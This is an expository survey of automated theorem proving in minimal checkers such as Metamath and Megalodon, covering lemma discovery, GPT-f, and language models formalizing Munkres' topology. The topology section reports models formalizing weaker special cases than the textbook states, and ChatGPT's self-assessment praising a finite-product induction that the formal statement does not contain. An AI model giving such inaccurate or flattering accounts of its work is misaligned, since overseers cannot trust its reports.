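- Axiom 2: (x → (y → z)) → ((x → y) → (x → z))
- Axiom 3: (¬x → ¬y) → (y → x)

Here is how the rule proves that every statement implies itself:

1. For D(2, 1), match the left side of axiom 2, x → (y → z), with axiom 1. They agree if z is x. The result is (x → y) → (x → x).
2. For D(D(2, 1), 1), match the left side of that result, x → y, with axiom 1, written with new variables as u → (v → u). They agree if x is u and y is v → u. The result is u → u.

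The whole proof is the expression D(D(2, 1), 1). Some combinations produce nothing. For example, D(3, 1) fails because the left side of axiom 3 ends in a negation and axiom 1 ends in an implication.

A prover that works backward with modus ponens has to invent the formula P in "P implies Q", just as it has to invent B for eqtr4i. Wernhard's program doesn't have this problem, because it lists the possible shapes of a proof and lets the matching determine every formula. The price is the number of shapes:

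| Uses of D | Possible expressions | Expressions that prove something | Different theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 54 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 405 | 132 | 60 |
| 5 | 30,618 | 4,628 | 516 |
| 7 | 2,814,669 | 198,617 | 5,282 |

As a benchmark, Wernhard took 1,374 theorems of propositional logic from set.mm and rewrote defined symbols such as "and" in terms of "implies" and "not". Straightforward enumeration, with limits on formula size and the number of proofs kept, found proofs of 554 of them.

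To find more, Wernhard looked for lemmas that would compress the proofs already found. If r proofs or parts of proofs use a subproof of size s, storing it once saves (r − 1) × s steps, so storing a ten-step subproof with 50 uses saves 490. Wernhard ranked the subproofs by steps saved, breaking ties in favor of simpler formulas, and added the best ones to the axioms for another round of enumeration. This brought the total to 697. Adding ready-made patterns that combine several steps into one brought it to 734, or 53%.

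The lemmas also helped conventional provers, which had played no part in selecting them. Each column uses a different set of lemmas:

| Prover | No lemmas | 100 lemmas | 1,000 lemmas | 12,000 lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire | 1,023 | 1,290 | 1,179 | 1,064 |
| E | 906 | 893 | 999 | 935 |
| Prover9 | 289 | 353 | 438 | 297 |
| leanCoP | 90 | 527 | 607 | 609 |

Vampire did best with a short list of lemmas, probably because it already derives and reuses its own facts and every extra axiom enlarges the search. LeanCoP gained the most because it cannot freely reuse what it has proved. Some of these gains are trivial, because a lemma may already contain a benchmark theorem. But the set of 100 lemmas covers only 62 theorems in this way, while Vampire proved 267 more.

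The ranking does not use the human library, set.mm, but other choices depended on it. Wernhard selected the combined patterns after analyzing set.mm, and picked the reported runs from a larger number because together they found many benchmark theorems. The typical run with lemmas found about 30 theorems beyond the original 554. Propositional logic is also an unusually easy domain, since a truth table can settle whether any statement is a theorem. Quantifiers would need a second rule, and Wernhard expects equality to need special treatment.

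### Two measures based on the human library

Other researchers have used set.mm to define what a good lemma is. *ATG* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which GPT-4 fails to prove that A implies A, the theorem above that takes two uses of D. Its benchmark uses about 2,000 theorems of propositional logic, sorted by how many layers of earlier theorems separate them from the axioms. A program starts with the axioms and gets credit for generating theorems that shorten the proofs of the benchmark's deeper theorems.

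One example is pm2.21dd, which concludes φ → χ from φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ. Its proof takes seven steps from the axioms, but only four if the program has already generated pm2.21i, which infers φ → χ from ¬φ.

Lin and colleagues use two measures. One is the average number of steps saved, with a penalty for generating too many theorems. The other, "human-aligned precision", is the share of generated theorems that are in set.mm. On their largest set of problems, they report:

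| Method | Theorems generated | Proof reduction | Human-aligned precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent patterns from the human library | 697 | 662 | 46.9% |
| Random choices | 136 | 61 | 0% |
| Tree search without learning | 28,870 | 531 | 0% |
| Tree search with a trained network | 35,798 | 549 | 0.8% |

(As printed, the formula for proof reduction subtracts the number of generated theorems. That would make the penalty for the trained network 35,798, so the reported scores presumably use a smaller one.)

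Precision measures resemblance to the human library by definition, and the other measure does so indirectly. A generated theorem counts as helpful if it matches one in set.mm or if its hypotheses and conclusion both occur as steps in the human proof. A lemma that allowed a completely different and shorter proof would get no credit. Lin and colleagues also used human material in training, treating library theorems as examples of successful searches.

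Yet the generated theorems were useful for training. When Lin and colleagues added theorems from their method to the training data, Holophrasm's success rate rose from 20.5% to 23.8%, and to 24.3% when they also included MetaGen's theorems. Their version of GPT-f improved from 30.9% to 33.5%. The method's precision was below 2% on all three of their problem sets, so theorems that people never recorded can evidently be good training material.

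*REFACTOR* goes furthest in imitating human choices. To make its training examples, a program takes a human proof that cites a theorem, such as a1i, which infers ψ → φ from φ, and replaces the citation with the theorem's full proof. A neural network then has to mark the steps that came from that theorem's proof. For theorems it had not seen in training, the largest network marked exactly the right steps 19.6% of the time. A method based on compression recovered the human theorem in only 1.7% of cases.

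Some of the network's mistakes were useful too. Of the 1,923 new theorems it produced, 1,907 came from wrong answers on this task that happened to form valid theorems, and 16 came from unaltered human proofs. The paper reports that these 16 could be used an average of 733.5 times each in the library, but one of them accounts for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses. Only 684 of the 1,923 had any use, and together they shortened the proofs of about half the library's theorems.

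Holophrasm proved 632 test theorems with these lemmas, but only 566 with lemmas chosen by compression. The difference seems to favor human examples over Wernhard's approach, but compression had less to find in set.mm than in raw proofs from an enumeration, because people had already turned the most useful repeated parts of the set.mm proofs into theorems.

Newer tools rely more broadly on human knowledge. *Proof-Refactor* (2026), for example, uses Claude Code to reorganize generated Lean proofs and extract parts of them as separate theorems. It may well choose better lemmas than any of these small networks, but it depends on a model trained on human text, so its results cannot show what a prover would do without such text.

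### Can a program recognize an interesting theorem?

Wernhard's results are the best reason to think that usefulness, at least, can be defined without human examples. In one set, half of the 64 lemmas ranked highest by steps saved proved a theorem from the benchmark, though the ranking used no information about which theorems people had recorded. The ranking and people's choices therefore both seem to depend partly on which facts keep recurring in proofs from these axioms.

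Simplicity could also explain part of that agreement. When Wernhard ordered the same lemmas by how deeply nested their formulas were, simplest first, even more of the top entries matched human theorems. People tend to write down simple statements, and a program that selects simple statements will often find the same ones. But every lemma in the set had already been useful at least twice, so simplicity doesn't explain all of the agreement.

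Difficulty alone is a poor guide to a statement's value, because MINIMO could increase it by padding the statement. Compression is more robust because padding doesn't make a lemma reusable, but it depends on which proofs are to be shortened. Wernhard's proofs came from an enumeration that started with the shortest ones, and a different set would favor different lemmas. A mathematician may also value a theorem that ends a long development and doesn't shorten other proofs.

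A program can also judge its ideas without a formula or human examples. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that used a set of principles and checked its ideas against examples it worked out itself. Poesia and colleagues recount that it arrived at the concept of a prime number and conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. AM did not try to prove its conjectures, and its principles were human advice about what to look for.

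AM could nevertheless introduce new concepts, which these newer systems cannot do. MINIMO keeps the definitions it starts with, Wernhard's conversion removes definitions altogether, and the lemmas in the other experiments use set.mm's existing vocabulary. To state that there is no largest prime, a prover that began with MINIMO's arithmetic axioms would have to spell out what "prime" means in terms of multiplication, and it would have to do so again in every later theorem about primes.

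## Recent use of minimal checkers by general-purpose language models

Researchers built GPT-f, Evariste and MINIMO specifically to prove theorems. Since 2025, people have also used general-purpose language models for this, by connecting them to a proof checker and letting them correct their own mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from users describing what worked for them, with no control group.

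### GPT-f's shortened proofs

GPT-f was the first neural prover useful to Metamath's contributors. In 2020 they accepted the 23 of its proofs that were shorter than the human ones and needed no extra axioms. One contributor was especially impressed that GPT-f had found much shorter proofs even after the community's recent "global minimization" of the library. A contributor who liked the symmetry of one new proof also found it easier to translate and noted that it did not depend on the existence of a class of all sets.

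GPT-f had probably trained on the human versions of most of these proofs, since its training data covered nearly the whole library. The 23 proofs therefore show that the model could sometimes improve on human work it had learned from. Its success rate is unknown because its developers do not report how many theorems they tried.

The developers also put a proof assistant based on GPT-f online and used it to formalize more than 200 theorems and exercises. They found it most useful for routine steps and for converting a library theorem into the form a proof needed, such as deduction form. Its mistakes were usually wrong substitutions into the right theorem, which a person could easily fix.

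### A topology textbook in two weeks

*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a much larger project. Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, had commercial language models formalize most of the general topology in a standard textbook by James Munkres, using Megalodon, Chad Brown's proof checker for set theory. Between November 21, 2025 and January 4, 2026, the models wrote about 160,000 lines, about 130,000 of them in the last two weeks. The formalization contains more than 1,500 theorems and lemmas. In the version published at the conference ITP 2026, Urban states that language models did all of the formalization.

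Codex, running the model ChatGPT 5.2, could edit the file and run the checker as often as necessary. Whenever nothing had changed in the session for 60 seconds, a script sent Codex the same prompt, an instruction to read a file of rules and keep working. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times over the two weeks. He also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Claude Code.

The rules required Codex to run Megalodon after every significant change and to prioritize well-known theorems. Codex could write `admit` to make the checker accept a step without proof, then return to that step later. Urban revised the rules repeatedly, and the paper includes the 14th version. He added one rule after Codex accidentally threw away 9,000 lines of its own work.

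Urban paid $200 a month for the subscription, so he estimates that the two weeks cost about $100. Paying per use would have cost far more. His hourly readings from a cost-tracking tool rose by about $890 in just under three days. At that rate, two weeks would have cost more than $4,000.

The longest proof, at 10,369 lines, is the main step of the Tietze extension theorem, by which any continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of a normal space extends continuously to the whole space. The textbook builds the extension as an infinite sum of corrections and assumes some facts about when such sums converge. Codex needed complete metric spaces for those facts, but the textbook defines them eight sections later, and Megalodon, like Metamath, does not let a proof refer to anything later in the file.

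Codex responded by writing out the corrections one at a time, adding 11 in almost four hours as the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408. It then changed its approach, moved the material on convergence before the theorem and proved what was missing. The work took about 20 hours in total, and about 6,000 lines of the final proof serve no purpose. Codex had the most trouble where the book left a gap, which suggests that it relied heavily on the book elsewhere, although it filled the gap without being told how.

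The language models also wrote the formal statements, which the checker cannot compare with the book. Urban reports that the models were sometimes "lazy" at first and formalized a special case instead of the general theorem. At least one such special case seems to remain. Munkres proves that the product of finitely many connected spaces is connected, but the formal version in Urban's appendix covers only two spaces. ChatGPT's own assessment, which Urban prints with a warning that it may be wrong, praises the theorem's "correct induction on finite products". The fault is minor because the general theorem follows from the case of two spaces.

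The appendix's version of the intermediate value theorem has a more serious flaw. It omits the assumption that the space is connected, and the theorem is false without it. The statement may be misprinted, since it also leaves out an argument that the same definition has elsewhere.

### How much automation Megalodon offers

Megalodon is less bare than Metamath. Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2025), in *Hammering Higher Order Set Theory*, give this line as a typical piece of a proof:

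```
apply In_irref delta. rewrite H2 at 2. exact Ldsa.
```

It contains three simple tactics, which apply a theorem, use an equation to replace part of the goal, and close the goal with a known fact. These tactics spare the prover from writing out every substitution, but unlike Lean's `ring`, they do no arithmetic or algebra. Brown's library for Megalodon has 999 theorems in 45,004 lines, and Brown and colleagues describe its proofs as detailed, "with little automation".

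Megalodon has an optional hammer, called `aby`, which passes a goal and a list of relevant theorems to outside provers. Brown and colleagues found that the provers solved 82% of 41,738 goals taken from the library's proofs. Replacing parts of proofs with calls to `aby` reduced the text to 46% of its original size. But the researchers took the relevant theorems from the existing proofs, so the provers did not have to find them. Megalodon also cannot yet turn an outside prover's answer into a proof it can check.

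Urban wrote scripts to let Codex use the hammer but found it "not very useful" so far. Codex therefore had to write most of the details itself, which made some proofs long. The proof of `double_map_continuous`, which presumably states that doubling a number is a continuous function, takes 411 lines.

### Human input in the topology project

A prover can thus get a long way in a system with little automation. This does not make it independent of people, as the six routes of human input show:

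| Route | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Rules and syntax | Megalodon's language and axioms of set theory |
| Interface | simple tactics, and a hammer of little use |
| Library | about 6,500 lines on sets and numbers |
| Training proofs | a few Megalodon proofs left in the library as examples, plus whatever the models had seen before |
| Pretraining text | a vast, undisclosed collection |
| Tasks and engineering | the textbook, the rules and occasional special instructions |

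Of these, only the interface was close to minimal. The textbook supplied the ideas for most of the proofs, so Codex mainly translated them and filled in details. MINIMO is much better evidence about human-free proving, even though it proved only elementary facts.

Urban argues that the choice of proof assistant matters less than people think, because the models had "very little exposure" to Megalodon. Such low exposure is plausible because few people use Megalodon, but Brown's library is on the web and OpenAI does not disclose its training data. The models were probably also trained on formal topology in other systems, such as Lean and Isabelle. Training on one formal proof of Urysohn's lemma would help a model write another, even in an unfamiliar language.

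### The same textbook in Isabelle

*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the project in a system with much stronger automation. ChatGPT 5.2 did the first part and Claude Opus 4.6 did the rest. In 24 active days, the models wrote 85,472 lines and proved all 806 results with no gaps. Urban, a co-author, again let the models write all the code.

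The models' knowledge of Isabelle was partly a hindrance. They tended to write commands like `by auto` immediately, which could start minutes of fruitless search. Bryant and colleagues think the models learned this habit from Isabelle proofs on the web. The researchers eventually allowed only `sorry`, Isabelle's equivalent of `admit`, in new code. A model first wrote an outline of the proof with `sorry` at every step. Isabelle's hammer then tried to prove each step, and the model broke any that failed into smaller ones.

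The lengths of three proofs show the difference between the systems:

| Theorem | Megalodon, the proof alone | Isabelle, the proof alone | Isabelle, whole section of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urysohn's lemma | 2,964 lines | 287 lines | 3,126 lines |
| Urysohn metrization | 2,174 lines | 1,196 lines | 3,373 lines |
| Tietze extension | 10,369 lines | 324 lines | 3,597 lines |

Bryant and colleagues explain that the Isabelle proofs are short partly because the models moved much of the work into separate lemmas. The last column includes these lemmas, which makes the totals look similar. This comparison unfairly favors Megalodon, because its proofs also rely on lemmas that the first column leaves out. The Tietze proof, for example, directly cites 106 other theorems.

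This is the closest thing to a comparison between a bare system and a rich one for general-purpose models, but it cannot show how much automation helped, because the Isabelle project also had a larger analysis library, used a newer model for much of the work, and benefited from Urban's experience with the first project. Both attempts succeeded, whereas GPT-f had done far worse on miniF2F in Metamath than in Lean. Stronger models may depend less on tactics, as long as someone gives them a textbook to follow.

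The largest project of this kind was in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody appears to have reported anything on this scale in a minimal checker, but that may only be because most people prefer to work in Lean.

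### What Metamath users say about language models

Metamath's own users have reported more modest results. In *Introducing ProofScaffold*, a February post to the mailing list, Yuan (2026) writes that set.mm is hard for language models to use because it is a single 48-megabyte file. Most of it is irrelevant to any one theorem, and Yuan finds that models given the whole file lose track of what matters and cite things that do not exist. ProofScaffold divides the library into packages, such as one for propositional logic, each with a list of the symbols and theorems it provides. A model working without the axiom of choice, for instance, would not see that axiom. ProofScaffold then reassembles the packages into an ordinary Metamath file for the usual checkers, so an error in ProofScaffold cannot make a false proof pass.

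Yuan gives no figures showing that this helps. In Urban's project, Codex worked in a single file that grew to 8 megabytes, searching for what it needed instead of reading the whole file. A large file is therefore not always an obstacle, though 48 megabytes may be harder to manage.

Another user, Glauco, gave Google's Gemini the ProofScaffold instructions and asked it to prove mp2, which applies modus ponens twice. Gemini replied with a short Python program, and Yuan confirmed that its logic was correct but could not yet run it because the packages were unfinished. The program says only which two earlier results to combine at each step:

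```
step4 = lb.mp("s1", h_phi, h_chi_nested)
```

In Metamath, the prover would also have to specify the formulas P and Q for modus ponens. Here ProofScaffold infers them, so it provides some help that Metamath does not. Mp2 is also a very easy theorem, and its proof is on the web.

In September 2025, Codex wrote the faulty Metamath checker for Goertzel and struggled to write one for Metamath Zero. By May 2026, after agents had helped complete a checker verified in Lean, Goertzel concluded that language models were good at fixing reported errors but had not been good at following a specification. Goertzel therefore had them write about 70 new tests from the specification, after which the remaining faults were fairly easy to fix. This fits Urban's experience with Megalodon, which reports every invalid step, so a model can keep correcting a proof until it passes. However, nothing reports when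 a theorem is weaker than the textbook's version.

No proof added to set.mm in 2026 appears to credit a language model, though contributors may have used one without mentioning it. The project also seems to have no policy on AI-written proofs. Megill used to make the final decision on what to include. After his death, Wheeler (2021), in *Discussion: Approving changes to the set.mm database*, proposed requiring every change to pass the automated checks and then a review by other contributors. This procedure would apply equally to human and machine proofs.

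### Whether people can read the proofs

A person reviewing a proof has to be able to follow it. Lindsay and colleagues measure how many intermediate results a reader has to remember, which is one aspect of readability. They imagine a lecturer who writes each result on a blackboard and erases it once no later step needs it. The peak is the largest number of results on the board at once, and the total is the sum of the number of results on the board after each step.

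Take mp2 again, whose hypotheses are φ, ψ and φ → (ψ → χ):

| Step | Metamath's order | Results on the board | Better order | Results on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ | 1 | φ | 1 |
| 2 | φ | 2 | φ → (ψ → χ) | 2 |
| 3 | φ → (ψ → χ) | 3 | ψ → χ | 1 |
| 4 | ψ → χ | 2 | ψ | 2 |
| 5 | χ | 1 | χ | 1 |

The better order lowers the peak from 3 to 2 and the total from 9 to 7, because ψ does not appear until the proof needs it.

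To find such orders, the program works back from the conclusion and completes the most demanding branch first. It gives a step without premises a weight of 1. For any other step, it sorts the weights of the premises from largest to smallest, w₁, w₂, …, wₖ, and takes the largest of

w₁, w₂ + 1, …, wₖ + k − 1.

In mp2, ψ → χ has two premises of weight 1, so its weight is 2. That is more than the weight of ψ, so the program derives ψ → χ first. When weights are equal, the program uses a second rule and favors the branch with more steps leading to it.

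Lindsay and colleagues applied this to 47,248 proofs in set.mm. In the 29,338 proofs that use each intermediate result only once, the peak fell by 12% on average and the total by 14%. In the other proofs, the peak fell by 24% and the total by 25%. For prmunb, the theorem that there is no largest prime, the peak fell from 9 to 6 and the total from 224 to 137. Metamath's stored order was about as demanding as a random one.

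Lindsay and colleagues did not test whether people find the new versions easier to read, and their measure counts a long formula the same as a short one. They also studied proofs from the library, nearly all written by people, so the results do not show whether proofs found without human guidance are readable.

The method could still make such proofs easier to follow, since it needs only the dependencies between steps. But it reorders steps without removing any. It would leave in the three steps of MINIMO's proof by induction that only show that an expression equals itself, and the 6,000 useless lines in Codex's proof of the Tietze theorem.

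Very short proofs can also be hard to read. Brown and colleagues replaced a 311-line proof about the ordering of numbers with a single call to `aby`. The original goes through three cases with three subcases each, and they note that a reader of the new version would have trouble telling that there are any cases.
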